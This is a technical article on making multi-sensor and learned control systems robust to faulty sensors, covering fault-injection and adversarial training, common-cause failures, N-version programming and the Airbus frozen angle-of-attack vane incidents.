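A more direct approach is to put faults into the training data. Engineers add an offset to one sensor's readings, freeze another's or make a third's drift, then train the network to give the correct output anyway. Unlike dropout, this can teach the network that a plausible reading may be false. The drawback is that the engineers have to think of the faults beforehand.

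The benefit of training on altered images can be narrow. According to *LIBERO-RIG*, OFT-Plus, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with extra training on such images, succeeded more often than the original when the camera had been turned (87% against 70%) or moved (79% against 59%). Its training had covered both changes. On every other fault, its success rate was within two percentage points of the original's. *RobustVLA* (2025) similarly found that a system designed to resist visual disturbances gained no general protection against non-visual ones.

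Training on one sensor fault can carry over to related faults. Suh and colleagues blacked out one of π0.5's cameras in 20% of its training examples and then tested it with the same camera frozen. Success rose from 2.7% to 53% for the scene camera and from zero to 30% for the wrist camera, probably because the model had learned to use the other camera more. Success with a frozen scene camera was still well below the roughly 95% that the same training produced when that camera was black. The engineers also knew in advance which camera would fail.

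### Training against an adversary

Random faults are often too small to matter or so large they are obvious. An alternative is to train a second network, the adversary, to find the faults that do the most harm. As the policy learns to resist these faults, the adversary learns to find new weaknesses.

Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, tried this on four simulated vehicles merging from a main road and a ramp into one lane. Each vehicle observes the relative position and speed of up to four neighbours. The simulation picks at random which vehicle misreads which neighbour, and the adversary chooses the errors in position and speed, up to a fixed limit. Its reward is the vehicles' total reward with the sign reversed:

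r′ = −(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄)

An adversary can gain by causing a collision or by making vehicles brake for no reason. When Shi and colleagues introduced one to policies that had trained only with random faults, it mostly caused needless braking. The best of these designs had about the same collision rate as before (13.3% against 12.9%), but merging took longer.

The vehicles also defend against faulty data with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier observations. The network estimates the probability that each neighbour's data are faulty, and it estimates the true values. The policy receives the raw observation, these probabilities and the estimated values, and learns how to use all three. The check relies on motion being continuous, because the vehicle has no second sensor for its neighbours.

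A conventionally trained policy collided in 22.9% of runs with the adversary's faults, even though it had trained on those faults. An improved training procedure reduced this to 15.1%, and adding the recurrent network reduced it to 12.5%. A conventional policy trained and tested without faults collided in 11.3% of runs.

That result is close to the one without faults, but the two come from different policies. Shi and colleagues also tested the best policy from six training runs. It collided in 2.4% of test runs without faults, 6.8% with the adversary it had trained against, 10.4% with random faults and 10.1% with a new adversary trained to defeat it. Faults raised its collision rate about fourfold in the two hardest tests. It collided more often with random faults than with the adversary it had trained against, so adversarial training did not cover all the easier cases. The adversary learns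 to produce the faults that most harm the current policy, so the policy may get little training on other faults.

The recurrent network detected 95.8% of the faults and raised a false alarm for only 0.06% of healthy observations. It reduced the average position error from 9.1 m to 3.4 m. In this test, 14% of the observations were faulty, and 99.6% of the network's alarms were real. If only 1 in 1,000 observations were faulty, about 61% of its alarms would be real. The network was also slower to detect gradual errors. In one example, a neighbour's position drifted by an extra metre at each step, and the network detected the fault only when the error had reached 4 m.

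The fixed limit on the errors is another restriction. Shi and colleagues argue that larger errors would be easy to detect anyway. This is plausible for a sudden jump but less so for an error that builds up slowly.

### What the training methods cost

In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) compared dropout, realistic faults and adversarial training on the same network. Their benchmark, MuViS-C, uses nine datasets in which a model estimates one quantity from several sensors, such as heart rate from a wristband or tyre temperature from a car's other measurements. They injected ten kinds of fault, including offsets, drift, spikes and stuck values, at 20 severity levels.

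The realistic-fault method first trained part of the network to reconstruct sensor signals that had been blanked, offset or made noisy, then trained the rest to make the estimate. The adversarial method changed the inputs, within a limit, in whatever direction most increased the error. The table shows how each method changed the network's error relative to ordinary training, calculated from Brandt and colleagues' averages across the nine datasets.

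| Training method | Healthy sensors | One faulty sensor | One faulty sensor, detected and replaced by its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor dropout | +27% | +10% | −24% |
| Realistic faults | +20% | −11% | −15% |
| Adversary | +33% | −3% | −2% |

All three methods made the network less accurate with healthy sensors. Brandt and colleagues emphasise the ratio of the network's error under faults to its error on clean data, and by that measure all three methods improved robustness. But the ratio also falls when the clean error rises. The dropout network's absolute error was higher than the ordinary network's both with and without a fault. A designer who expects faults to be rare would have little reason to use dropout alone.

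Dropout worked best once the faulty sensor had been identified by other means. When the software replaced that sensor's readings with their average value from training, the dropout network's error was 3.4% higher than with healthy sensors. The replacement turns a false reading into a missing one, which dropout trains a network to handle. Dropout therefore works well with a separate monitor, such as the one Ziegler and colleagues attached to a frozen walking policy.

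Training on realistic faults gave the best average protection without a detector, including against drift, which was not in the training. Results varied widely, though, and on the heart-rate data this method nearly doubled the error under faults. Two models made of decision trees, with no special training, had lower average errors under faults than any version of the network, so changing the kind of model may help more than changing the training.

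The benchmark faults one sensor at a time and leaves the others clean. This can show how much each sensor matters, but it also means the correct information is always available elsewhere in the input. Brandt and colleagues leave correlated failures of several sensors to later versions.

### Gates that weight sensors at run time

Dropout and fault training produce one fixed network. A gate is a small added network that calculates each sensor's weight afresh from the current inputs. With two distances, the estimate becomes

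x̂ = g·y₁ + (1 − g)·y₂

where the gate's output g lies between 0 and 1. A gate could learn to lower g when the image is washed out by glare and raise it again in good light, which no fixed weight can do.

It still has to learn this from examples. For a squared error, the signal that training sends to the gate is

2(x̂ − x)(y₁ − y₂)

When the sensors agree, y₁ − y₂ is zero and the gate learns nothing, however much data there is. When the sensors are healthy but noisy, it learns which one is noisier. To learn about faults, it needs examples in which the sensors disagree and the correct answer is known. A gate that estimates the camera's reliability from its image also has trouble with a frozen picture, because each frame looks good by itself.

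Gates in robotics often have another purpose. Shikada and colleagues describe methods that shift weight between inputs according to the phase of a task, for example from vision to touch after a robot grasps an object. These methods assume every input is available.

Changing how much weight a finished network gives each input seems to do little. Suh and colleagues noticed that π0.5 gave more attention to the working camera after blackout training. Imposing a similar division of attention on a model without that training raised its success with a black scene camera only from 22% to 26.7%. The trained model succeeded 94.7% of the time, so the training must have changed more than the division of attention.

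Replacing the model's internal features for the faulty camera with their average from training raised success from 22.7% to 64.7% in the same situation. But the share of runs in which the arm knocked other objects out of place rose from 6.7% to 13.3%. Suh and colleagues suggest that the black image had made the robot move less, while the model may have processed the average features as a valid view. The software also had to be told which camera had failed.

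### Choosing the sensors that surprise a world model least

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, propose a way to choose sensors without examples of their faults. Their agent has a world model, a network that predicts how the agent's situation will change after each action. A faulty sensor's readings should differ from the prediction more than a healthy sensor's do, so the agent keeps the set of sensors whose readings differ from it least.

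At each step, the model has a summary h of the past and uses it to predict its next internal state z. It then updates this prediction using the readings x_S from a set of sensors S. Surprise is the distance between the two:

surprise(S) = KL[ q(z | h, x_S) ‖ p(z | h) ]

Here p is the prediction, q is the updated prediction, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The agent chooses the S with the smallest surprise and acts on the resulting state.

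For two normal curves with the same standard deviation σ and centres d apart, the divergence is d²/(2σ²). Suppose the model in case two predicted an obstacle at 43 m, with a standard deviation of 2 m. If the camera alone moves the estimate to 51 m, the divergence is 8²/8 = 8. If the radar alone moves it to 42 m, the divergence is 1²/8 ≈ 0.1. The agent would drop the camera, using the prediction as a third source to decide between the two sensors.

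With seven sensors there are 128 possible sets, too many to try at every step, so Zollicoffer and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Measure the surprise of each sensor alone, with the others blanked.
2. Rank the sensors from most to least surprising.
3. Starting with all the sensors, blank the most surprising one, then the next as well, and so on, measuring the surprise each time.
4. Use the state with the lowest surprise found in steps 1 and 3.

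This takes about 14 evaluations and performed about as well in their tests as trying every set. The agent also trains with random sensor dropout, because a blank sensor would otherwise be surprising in itself.

The driving tests used the simulator CARLA and three tasks: a stop sign, a right turn and a four-lane road. Up to five sensors failed through random noise, glare, unstable brightness or delay. In Zollicoffer and colleagues' plots, the ordinary agent's score fell most steeply as more sensors failed, often to around zero or below. An agent trained with random dropout but no way to choose sensors remained vulnerable to glare and delay. One trained on noisy data coped with moderate noise, but its score fell as failures increased. The surprise-based agent's score fell only slightly, even with several failed sensors, and its advantage was largest under glare and unstable brightness.

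Delay was harder for every agent, although the surprise-based agent kept a positive score. A delayed image is a real view of the recent past, so it probably differs little from the prediction. Slow drift can mislead the method for a similar reason.

The navigation tests used Safety Gymnasium, in which a simulated robot must reach a goal or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The robot had three overlapping camera views, and the surprise-based agent again scored best under the simulated failures.

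These results are encouraging, but the sensors in the driving tests were unusually informative. Four of the seven were versions of a bird's-eye map drawn by the simulator, which a real car doesn't have, and one of the four contained all the available information about the scene. If one of these maps was still working, the agent could have driven well with every other sensor switched off.

A reading with low surprise can also be wrong. When another car cuts in, the correct distance has high surprise under the world model, as it would under any learned predictor, while the old distance from a frozen camera has low surprise. A rule that favors the input with lower surprise would therefore keep the frozen camera.

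In all the experiments with several sensors, at least one sensor was always unaffected. The method depends on this, because some set of sensors always has the lowest surprise, even if all of them are wrong. For agents with only one sensor, Zollicoffer and colleagues add a threshold. If an observation differs from the model's reconstruction of it by much more than usual, the agent ignores the observation and acts on its own predictions. These gradually drift from the real situation until the agent accepts a reading again.

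## Independence, and what a second sensor is worth without it

So far we have assumed that the camera and the radar in the running example fail independently. Most of the methods above rely on a similar assumption. A vote works only while most of the sensors are healthy, and an agent that keeps the least surprising sensors needs at least one healthy sensor. These conditions can fail far more often when a single cause affects several sensors at once than when sensors break down separately.

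### What independence means

Two sensors fail independently if the failure of one leaves the probability of the other's failure unchanged. If A stands for "the camera fails" and B for "the radar fails", this means

P(B | A) = P(B), or equivalently P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

In the running example, the probability that both the camera and the radar fail is one in a million if their failures are independent. The probability is higher if they tend to fail together, as they might when the car drives into a hailstorm.

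Designers often rely on physical separation, different technology or separate suppliers to keep failures independent. Each helps, but none guarantees independence. A single stone is unlikely to break two cameras at opposite ends of a windscreen, but a low sun can blind both. A radar in place of one camera would still work in that light, but it may share a power supply and clock with the remaining camera. Buying the radar from another company reduces the risk that one team's mistake affects both sensors, but the two companies may have used the same chip, specification or training data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public data and often start from the same base models.

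Whether two sensors fail independently also depends on the cause of the failure. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that redundant hardware works well because failures from physical wear can be independent, but that failures from software design faults are not necessarily so. Two identical radars will probably wear out at different times, but if their software mishandles a certain kind of echo, both will mishandle it whenever they receive it.

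### What sources can share

| Shared cause | How it can corrupt both sources |
|---|---|
| Weather | Heavy rain blurs the camera image and weakens the radar echo; on an Airbus A321 in 2014, two angle-of-attack vanes froze |
| Power | A voltage drop restarts both sensors, and neither reports for several seconds |
| Clock | Both readings carry the wrong time, so the car treats old distances as current |
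| Calibration | A workshop aligns both sensors to the same crooked target |
| Signal-processing software | A faulty filter, used in both the radar and the lidar, discards real echoes |
| Map | Both systems ignore a stationary object because the map wrongly lists it as a bridge |
| Training data | Neither network has seen an overturned lorry, so both miss one |
| Reference used for correction | Software keeps adjusting the radar to match the camera, so the radar acquires the camera's bias |

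The last cause is easy to overlook because the correction looks like good maintenance. On the second 737 MAX flight, a correction like this carried the faulty vane's error into the airspeed reading.

A shared component can make a cross-check useless for some faults. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two pieces of software that were supposed to check each other's work on a satellite catalogue. Both imported the same constants for the satellites' status codes, so any wrong constant made both of them wrong, and no input could make them disagree about a code.

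Models that share data can also fail together. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that different AI models voting on a decision still belong to one "fault domain" if they all read the same corrupted evidence. Comparing the outputs of two networks that process one camera's image can reveal some of their mistakes, but not a dirty lens, because it affects both.

### Where redundancy stops helping

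Possenti and colleagues sort faults into five categories and argue that redundancy protects a car much better against some than against others. It works reasonably well when a condition such as glare affects only one kind of sensor. They expect it to fail for calibration faults, software faults and "synergistic" faults, in which two different faults interact.

Their open-source toolkit has 94 routines that imitate these faults in recorded data, 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar.

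| Category | Routines | Example | Difficulty for redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 26 | A lidar's laser weakens with age | Usually small, because the damage is in one device |
| Environmental | 34 | Glare, fog or mud | Small if the condition affects only one kind of sensor |
| Calibration | 9 | Vibration shifts one sensor relative to another | Each sensor looks healthy, and changing their weights cannot remove the offset |
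| Software | 16 | Images freeze or arrive late | The data are already wrong when they reach the fusion software |
| Synergistic | 9 | Moisture enters through a cracked lens | The result can look like ordinary clutter, and detectors built for single faults may miss it |

This argument combines two separate problems. Some of these faults are hard to notice, and some affect several sensors at once. A frozen camera image is a software fault, but a working radar's readings will still conflict with it. Redundancy fails only if the same software also freezes the radar. Possenti and colleagues reason from the catalogue and do not measure how often either problem occurs.

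The toolkit can't yet settle the question, because it processes the camera, lidar and radar data separately and puts at most one fault in each frame. An engineer could schedule faults in two sensors for the same moment, but this would not always reproduce a shared cause. For example, if a shared clock fault made both sensors half a second late, then at 10 m per second both distances would be 5 m too long and the residual would be zero. The toolkit's preset delays are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8 seconds for the camera and 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds for the radar, so no camera delay matches a radar delay.

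### The arithmetic of a shared cause

The beta-factor model, a standard tool in reliability engineering, splits each sensor's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from a cause that disables all the sensors together, and the rest occur independently. If each sensor fails with probability p, the probability that two fail together is

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose p is 0.001 and 5% of failures have a shared cause:

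0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 51 in a million

This is 51 times the figure for independent sensors, and the shared cause accounts for about 98% of it.

A majority vote among three sensors fails when at least two of them do. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is approximately

βp + 3((1 − β)p)² ≈ 53 in a million

The table gives the results for other values of β, in failures per million.

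| Failures with a shared cause | Both of two sensors fail | Majority of three fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 1% | 11 | 13 | 10 |
| 5% | 51 | 53 | 50 |
| 10% | 101 | 102 | 100 |

A third sensor still helps to show which of the others is wrong, but it does almost nothing about the shared cause. Making the sensors more reliable doesn't help much either. If a manufacturer eliminated 90% of the independent failures, each sensor's failure probability would fall from 1,000 to 145 in a million, but the probability of both failing would only drop from 51 to 50 in a million. Reducing the shared fraction of failures from 5% to 1% would instead lower it to 11 in a million.

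A second sensor with a 5% shared fraction is still worth having, because it reduces the probability of having no working sensor about twentyfold, from 1,000 to 51 in a million. The beta-factor model is crude, though. It assumes that a shared cause always disables every sensor, but rain might blind a camera and only weaken a radar.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, use the correlation ρ between two systems' failures instead. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the systems always fail together. For small p,

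P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

With ρ = 0.05 and p = 0.001, this again gives 51 in a million. Engineers can calculate ρ from a record of both systems' errors without knowing their causes.

### Some situations are hard for everyone

Two systems that share no parts can still fail together, because they face the same situations and some are harder than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) develops this idea for programs that different people write for the same task.

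Let θ be the probability that a separately built system fails in a particular situation. In that situation, two such systems fail independently, so both fail with probability θ². Averaging over all situations gives

P(one fails) = mean of θ

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is the probability that two independent systems fail together. The variance measures how much the difficulty varies between situations. It is never negative, so systems of this kind fail together at least as often as independent ones, and equally often only if every situation is equally hard.

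Suppose a system fails with probability 0.1 in 1% of situations, such as driving into a low sun, and never fails otherwise. Its overall failure probability is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, as in the running example. Two such systems fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or 100 in a million, which is 100 times what it would be if their failures were independent. If one system has failed, the situation must be among that 1%, so the other fails with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001.

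The effect depends on how concentrated the difficulty is. Each system in the next table fails once in 1,000 situations overall.

| Share of situations that are hard | Failure probability in those situations | Both fail, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the second system adds nothing. In very hard situations, voting can make failure more likely. If three systems each fail 60% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote fails 65% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee therefore give a condition for when several versions are better than one.

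The model assumes that the same situations are hard for both systems. Littlewood and Miller relaxed this in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which allows different development methods to produce different patterns of difficulty. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures how far the two patterns of difficulty coincide:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

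The covariance between two sensors' failures can be negative. Suppose the camera fails with probability 0.1 in low sun, which makes up 1% of driving, and the radar fails with probability 0.1 near large metal structures, which make up another 1%. If the two conditions never occur together, the sensors never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent. If half of the low-sun driving is also near metal structures, they fail together 50 times in a million. A designer choosing a second sensor should therefore consider the conditions in which it fails as well as how often it fails.

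### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested independence in N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a voter takes the majority output. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests.

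They then ran every version on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. But several versions often failed on the same input, and in some cases eight did.

Eight versions failing together would be extremely unlikely if the versions were independent. Even if all 21 versions that ever failed had each failed on 1% of inputs, a higher rate than any of them had, the chance of seeing eight fail together at least once in a million tests would be less than 1 in 50,000. Knight and Leveson concluded that a model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level", as Ganssle quotes on his blog.

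Eckhardt and Lee's theory offers a likely explanation. In a questionnaire, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

The experiment covered one problem, one specification and mostly inexperienced programmers, so failures in other projects could be more or less correlated. Knight and Leveson also counted a version as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, even if its final launch decision was right. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it. The experiment shows that writing programs separately is not enough to make their failures independent, though it doesn't show that voting is useless.

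### Networks that make the same mistakes

Different neural networks are also likely to make errors on the same inputs. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or to sort small photographs into ten classes, then measured the correlation between the two networks' errors.

| Training data | Correlation, letters | Correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
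| Same for both networks | 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Separate | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.65 to 0.66 |

Giving the two networks different architectures or starting weights made almost no difference. With separate data, each letter network was wrong about 10% of the time. At a correlation of 0.58, when one network misreads a letter, the other also misreads it about 62% of the time, compared with about 10% if their errors were independent.

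Different views of the object helped more. When five networks each saw three-dimensional digits from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25. At least three of the five were right for 82% of digits, while independence would give 90%. The comparison is rough because these networks did a different task from the others. Different angles are also a weak substitute for a camera and a radar.

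Gottschalk and colleagues also trained two letter networks to avoid each other's errors. A mild penalty for shared errors reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but this was no use because the networks made more mistakes, and their average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

Research on language models that write code has found similar limits in much larger networks. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that majority voting among programs achieved less than half the gain expected if their failures were independent. Using different models helped more than changing the programming language or the instructions. Even so, the best pair of models was 97% reliable, slightly less than one of the two, GPT-OSS, which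 was 98% reliable alone.

Voting can still reduce failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a three-version vote cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. But it also cites Goel and colleagues' finding that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites evidence that voting can amplify misconceptions that the models share. None of this work measured perception networks. If Goel and colleagues' result also applies to perception networks, improving two of them would reduce their errors, but the two would share a larger fraction of the errors that remain.

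### Can two channels multiply their reliability?

Mobileye's robotaxi design, with one system for cameras and another for lidar and radar, depends on the two rarely failing together. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, made the numerical case for this kind of design while working at Intel, which owned Mobileye. He argues that a car which fuses all its sensors into one channel may drive badly if any of them fails. If each of two channels can drive the car safely alone, there is danger only if both fail at once.

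Weast supposes that each channel goes 10,000 hours between safety-related failures. Assuming independence, he multiplies the two figures to get 100 million hours for the whole car, ten times his target of 10 million. He describes this as 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but by his own estimate of one injury accident per 50,000 hours of human driving, it would be 2,000 times safer.

The multiplication would also greatly reduce the testing needed. Weast estimates that 100 cars could demonstrate 10,000 hours for a channel in a few months, whereas testing the whole car against the 10-million-hour target would be infeasible.

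The objection is that nobody has shown the channels to be independent, and even a small fraction of shared failures would make the car miss its target. If 1% of each channel's failures have a shared cause, both channels fail together about once in a million hours, ten times as often as the target allows. The car meets the target only if no more than about 1 in 1,100 of each channel's failures has a shared cause.

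Showing that the fraction is this low would cancel the saving in testing. For 95% confidence, engineers would have to observe about 3,300 failures of one channel without the other failing at the same time. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that would take 33 million hours. Testing the whole car directly against the target would take about 30 million hours without a failure. Gottschalk and colleagues prove more generally that showing the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the complete system. Butler and Finelli likewise conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability.

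Separate channels are still a sensible design, because with 1% of failures shared, the two fail together about a hundredth as often as either fails alone. But the figure of 100 million hours comes from assuming the channels fail independently, so it isn't evidence of how the car will perform.

Even if two channels are independent, their error rates multiply for either missed obstacles or false alarms, but not both. If the car brakes whenever either channel detects an obstacle, it misses an obstacle only when both channels do, but the false alarms of the two channels add up. If it brakes only when both channels agree, it has fewer false alarms, but it misses an obstacle whenever either channel does. Weast prefers the extra false alarms because needless braking does not cause a crash if the driver behind keeps a safe distance, though he acknowledges that drivers often follow too closely.

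## Why agreeing sensors can all be wrong

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 109 people on board began a descent over northern Spain that its pilots had not ordered. Two of its three angle-of-attack vanes had frozen at nearly the same angle. The flight computers later rejected the third vane, the only one still working.

Engineers wrote the logic in those computers by hand, and none of it was learned. The case is still worth studying closely because its records are so complete. The flight recorder stored 823 parameters, and the investigators published a timeline accurate to the second at the critical moments.

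### Two frozen vanes on an Airbus A321

According to the interim report by Germany's air accident investigators, BFU (2015), the aircraft took off from Bilbao in rain. About eight minutes later, in air at −35 °C, vane 1's reading stuck at 4.2°, and vane 2's stuck at 4.6° a minute after that. A frozen vane keeps the angle at which it froze, so neither reading looked wrong at first.

To prevent a stall, the A321's computers lower the nose if the measured angle of attack passes a limit, until the angle falls back to that limit. The limit falls as the Mach number (the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) rises. During the climb, the limit fell while the sensor readings stayed frozen. When the co-pilot noticed something odd in the speed display and switched off the autopilot, the limit was 4.2° and the computers' value for the angle was 4.5°, so the stall protection activated.

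A frozen reading does not fall when the nose drops, so the computers kept pushing the nose down. The co-pilot pulled his sidestick back as far as three-quarters of its travel, but the rate of descent still reached 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds the captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off near 27,000 feet, about 4,000 feet below where the descent had begun.

The fault could have been worse, because the protection reinforced the condition that triggered it. Lowering the nose speeds up the aircraft, which lowers the limit and leaves the frozen angle reading even further above it. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015), an order from the European aviation regulator, warns that in the worst case even pulling the stick fully back cannot stop the nose-down command.

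The computers rejected vane 3 a little over a minute after the protection took over, so the rejection did not start the descent. While vanes 1 and 2 were available, the computers calculated the angle from those two alone and used vane 3, the healthy one, only for comparison. Only in that comparison could vane 3 have exposed the fault, but the computers rejected it because it disagreed with the other two.

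For almost an hour the captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. The airline's technicians suggested by text message that the crew look up the three angles and, if necessary, switch off the unit that processed vane 3. The crew did so, but nothing changed because the computers were already ignoring that unit, and the crew turned it back on. Sixteen minutes later the technicians wrote that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen, and then that switching off unit 2 might be enough. The crew switched off unit 2, and the aircraft flew normally again.

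The computers had still not identified the correct vane. They had rejected unit 3 and lost unit 2, so only one unit remained, and they changed to a simpler control mode without this protection. Airbus then told crews facing the same problem to switch off two of the three units, which forces the computers into that mode.

### Why the rule rejected the healthy vane

The rule rejected any unit whose angle was too far from the mean of all three. BFU does not give vane 3's reading at that moment, so suppose it read the true angle and that this was 2.0°. The mean would then be 3.6°.

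| Vane | Reading | Distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 4.2° | 0.6° |
| 2 (frozen) | 4.6° | 1.0° |
| 3 (healthy) | 2.0° | 1.6° |

Any threshold between 1.0° and 1.6° removes vane 3, the healthy one, and keeps the other two. Taking the median would not have helped, because the median, 4.2°, comes from one of the iced vanes. The two remaining readings differ by only 0.4° and will stay that close while the ice lasts.

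If the frozen readings are a and b and the true angle is t, the healthy reading's distance from the mean is

⅔ × |t − (a + b)/2|

The healthy vane looks more like the outlier as the frozen pair becomes more wrong, so a majority rule works worst when the error matters most. With the A321's values, the healthy vane is the furthest from the mean whenever the true angle is below 3.8° or above 5.0°.

All three vanes were the same model from the same manufacturer. The manufacturer's engineers examined them after the flight, with the investigators present, and found no contamination, damage or defect that could explain the blockage. EASA concluded that this type was more vulnerable to harsh conditions than a newer one from another company. It ordered airlines to fit the newer type in the two main positions but allowed a vane of an older type to stay in the standby position. This makes freezing less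 likely, and an aircraft with both types is less exposed to a weakness in either design, although the two main vanes can still share a weakness.

Peter Lemme, a former Boeing avionics supervisor, argues in Satcom Guru's *737 AoA and Redundancy* (2019) that adding a third angle-of-attack vane without a better way to recognise a failed one may make a system more complex and less available.

### Two other Airbus cases

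Frozen vanes had already contributed to a fatal accident on 27 November 2008, when an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft three days earlier without properly covering the vanes, and water got into at least two of them. The water froze at cruising altitude, and two vanes stuck at 4.2° and 3.7°.

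The flight was a check before the aircraft went back to its owner. At about 3,000 feet, the crew slowed down to confirm that the stall protection would come on. It never did, because the measured angle was stuck at a cruising value. The aircraft was close to a stall when vane 3, which still worked, set off the stall warning, and the pilots lost control during the recovery. The frozen angle had the opposite effect on the A321, where it triggered a protection that the aircraft did not need.

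The frozen vanes were only part of the cause, as the French investigators also faulted the crew for improvising the test at such a low altitude. Albright (2016), who reproduces extracts from their report, gives the second angle as 3.8°. According to the extracts, the monitoring gave no warning of the blockage, which affected both vanes at about the same time and at nearly the same angle. However, one computer had estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another had calculated it from the takeoff weight and the fuel burned. The two weights did not match, which triggered a message to check them, but the crew missed it.

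A third case involved an Airbus A330 on which every vane stuck during a climb. The autopilot disconnected, and the stall protection came on as the Mach number rose. EASA's *Withdrawal Statement PAD 12-147* (2014) says that the vanes all had a new cover plate, designed to keep ice off the base of the sensor, and that the plate may have contributed to the sticking. Because every vane was stuck, no voting rule could have found the correct angle of attack from their readings.

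Airbus later wrote better monitoring software for the A330. FlightGlobal reports that this software still missed some blockages, so Airbus revised it again.

### Faults that leave every residual unchanged

The frozen vanes differed by 0.4°, so a sensitive enough test could in principle have detected a discrepancy. But some shared faults don't change the residual at all.

When all the sensors measure the same quantity, an equal error c in each reading shifts the estimate by c but cancels out of every residual. In the running example, if the obstacle is 42 m away and the camera and radar both read 8 m too long, they give the same readings as healthy sensors would for an obstacle 50 m away.

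The same holds for sensors that measure different things. In the measurement model y = Hx + e + f, a real change of c in the state would change the readings of healthy sensors by Hc. Now suppose the state stays the same but a fault happens to add exactly that pattern:

f = Hc

With the inverse-variance weights in a diagonal matrix W, the combined estimate is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWy

Adding Hc to the readings gives a new estimate:

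x̂′ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(y + Hc) = x̂ + c

This works because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH is the identity matrix, which leaves c unchanged. The new residual is

r′ = (y + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = y − Hx̂ = r

The estimate has moved by c, but none of the residuals have changed. Liu, Ning and Reiter proved this for power grid meters in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009). Grid operators use the size of the residual to find bad readings.

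Such a fault can occur when the sensors differ. For example, a car might measure its distance to a lorry, its distance to a road sign beyond the lorry, and the gap between the two. The third reading should equal the second minus the first.

| Situation | Lorry | Sign | Gap | Do the readings fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 42 m | 60 m | 18 m | Yes |
| Only the lorry reading is wrong | 50 m | 60 m | 18 m | No, the gap should be 10 m |
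| Fault with c = (8, 0) | 50 m | 60 m | 10 m | Yes |
| Fault with c = (8, 8) | 50 m | 68 m | 18 m | Yes |

The errors can differ. With c = (8, 0), one reading is 8 m too long, another 8 m too short, and the third is correct. With c = (8, 8), the gap sensor works correctly but still agrees with two wrong distances.

Sensors that break down separately will almost never give wrong readings that agree, but a shared cause can make wrong readings agree exactly. For example, if a clock fault delays every reading by the same amount, the readings all describe a real but earlier state, so they are fully consistent with one another no matter how many sensors there are or what they measure.

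Faults that shift both sensors by nearly the same amount are also hard to detect. Suppose the camera reads 8 m too long and the radar 6 m too long. The combined estimate is then 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.4 m too long, but the gap between the two readings shifts by only 2 m. A 3-sigma test on that gap would detect the fault in about 2% of checks.

### Why a better detector does not help

When a fault has the form Hc, the readings equal H(x + c) + e, which is what healthy sensors would produce if the state were x + c. The readings therefore contain no sign of the fault, even for a neural network to find. Any detector that sees only these readings, whether a threshold on a residual or a large network, will raise an alarm exactly as often as it would raise a false alarm in state x + c.

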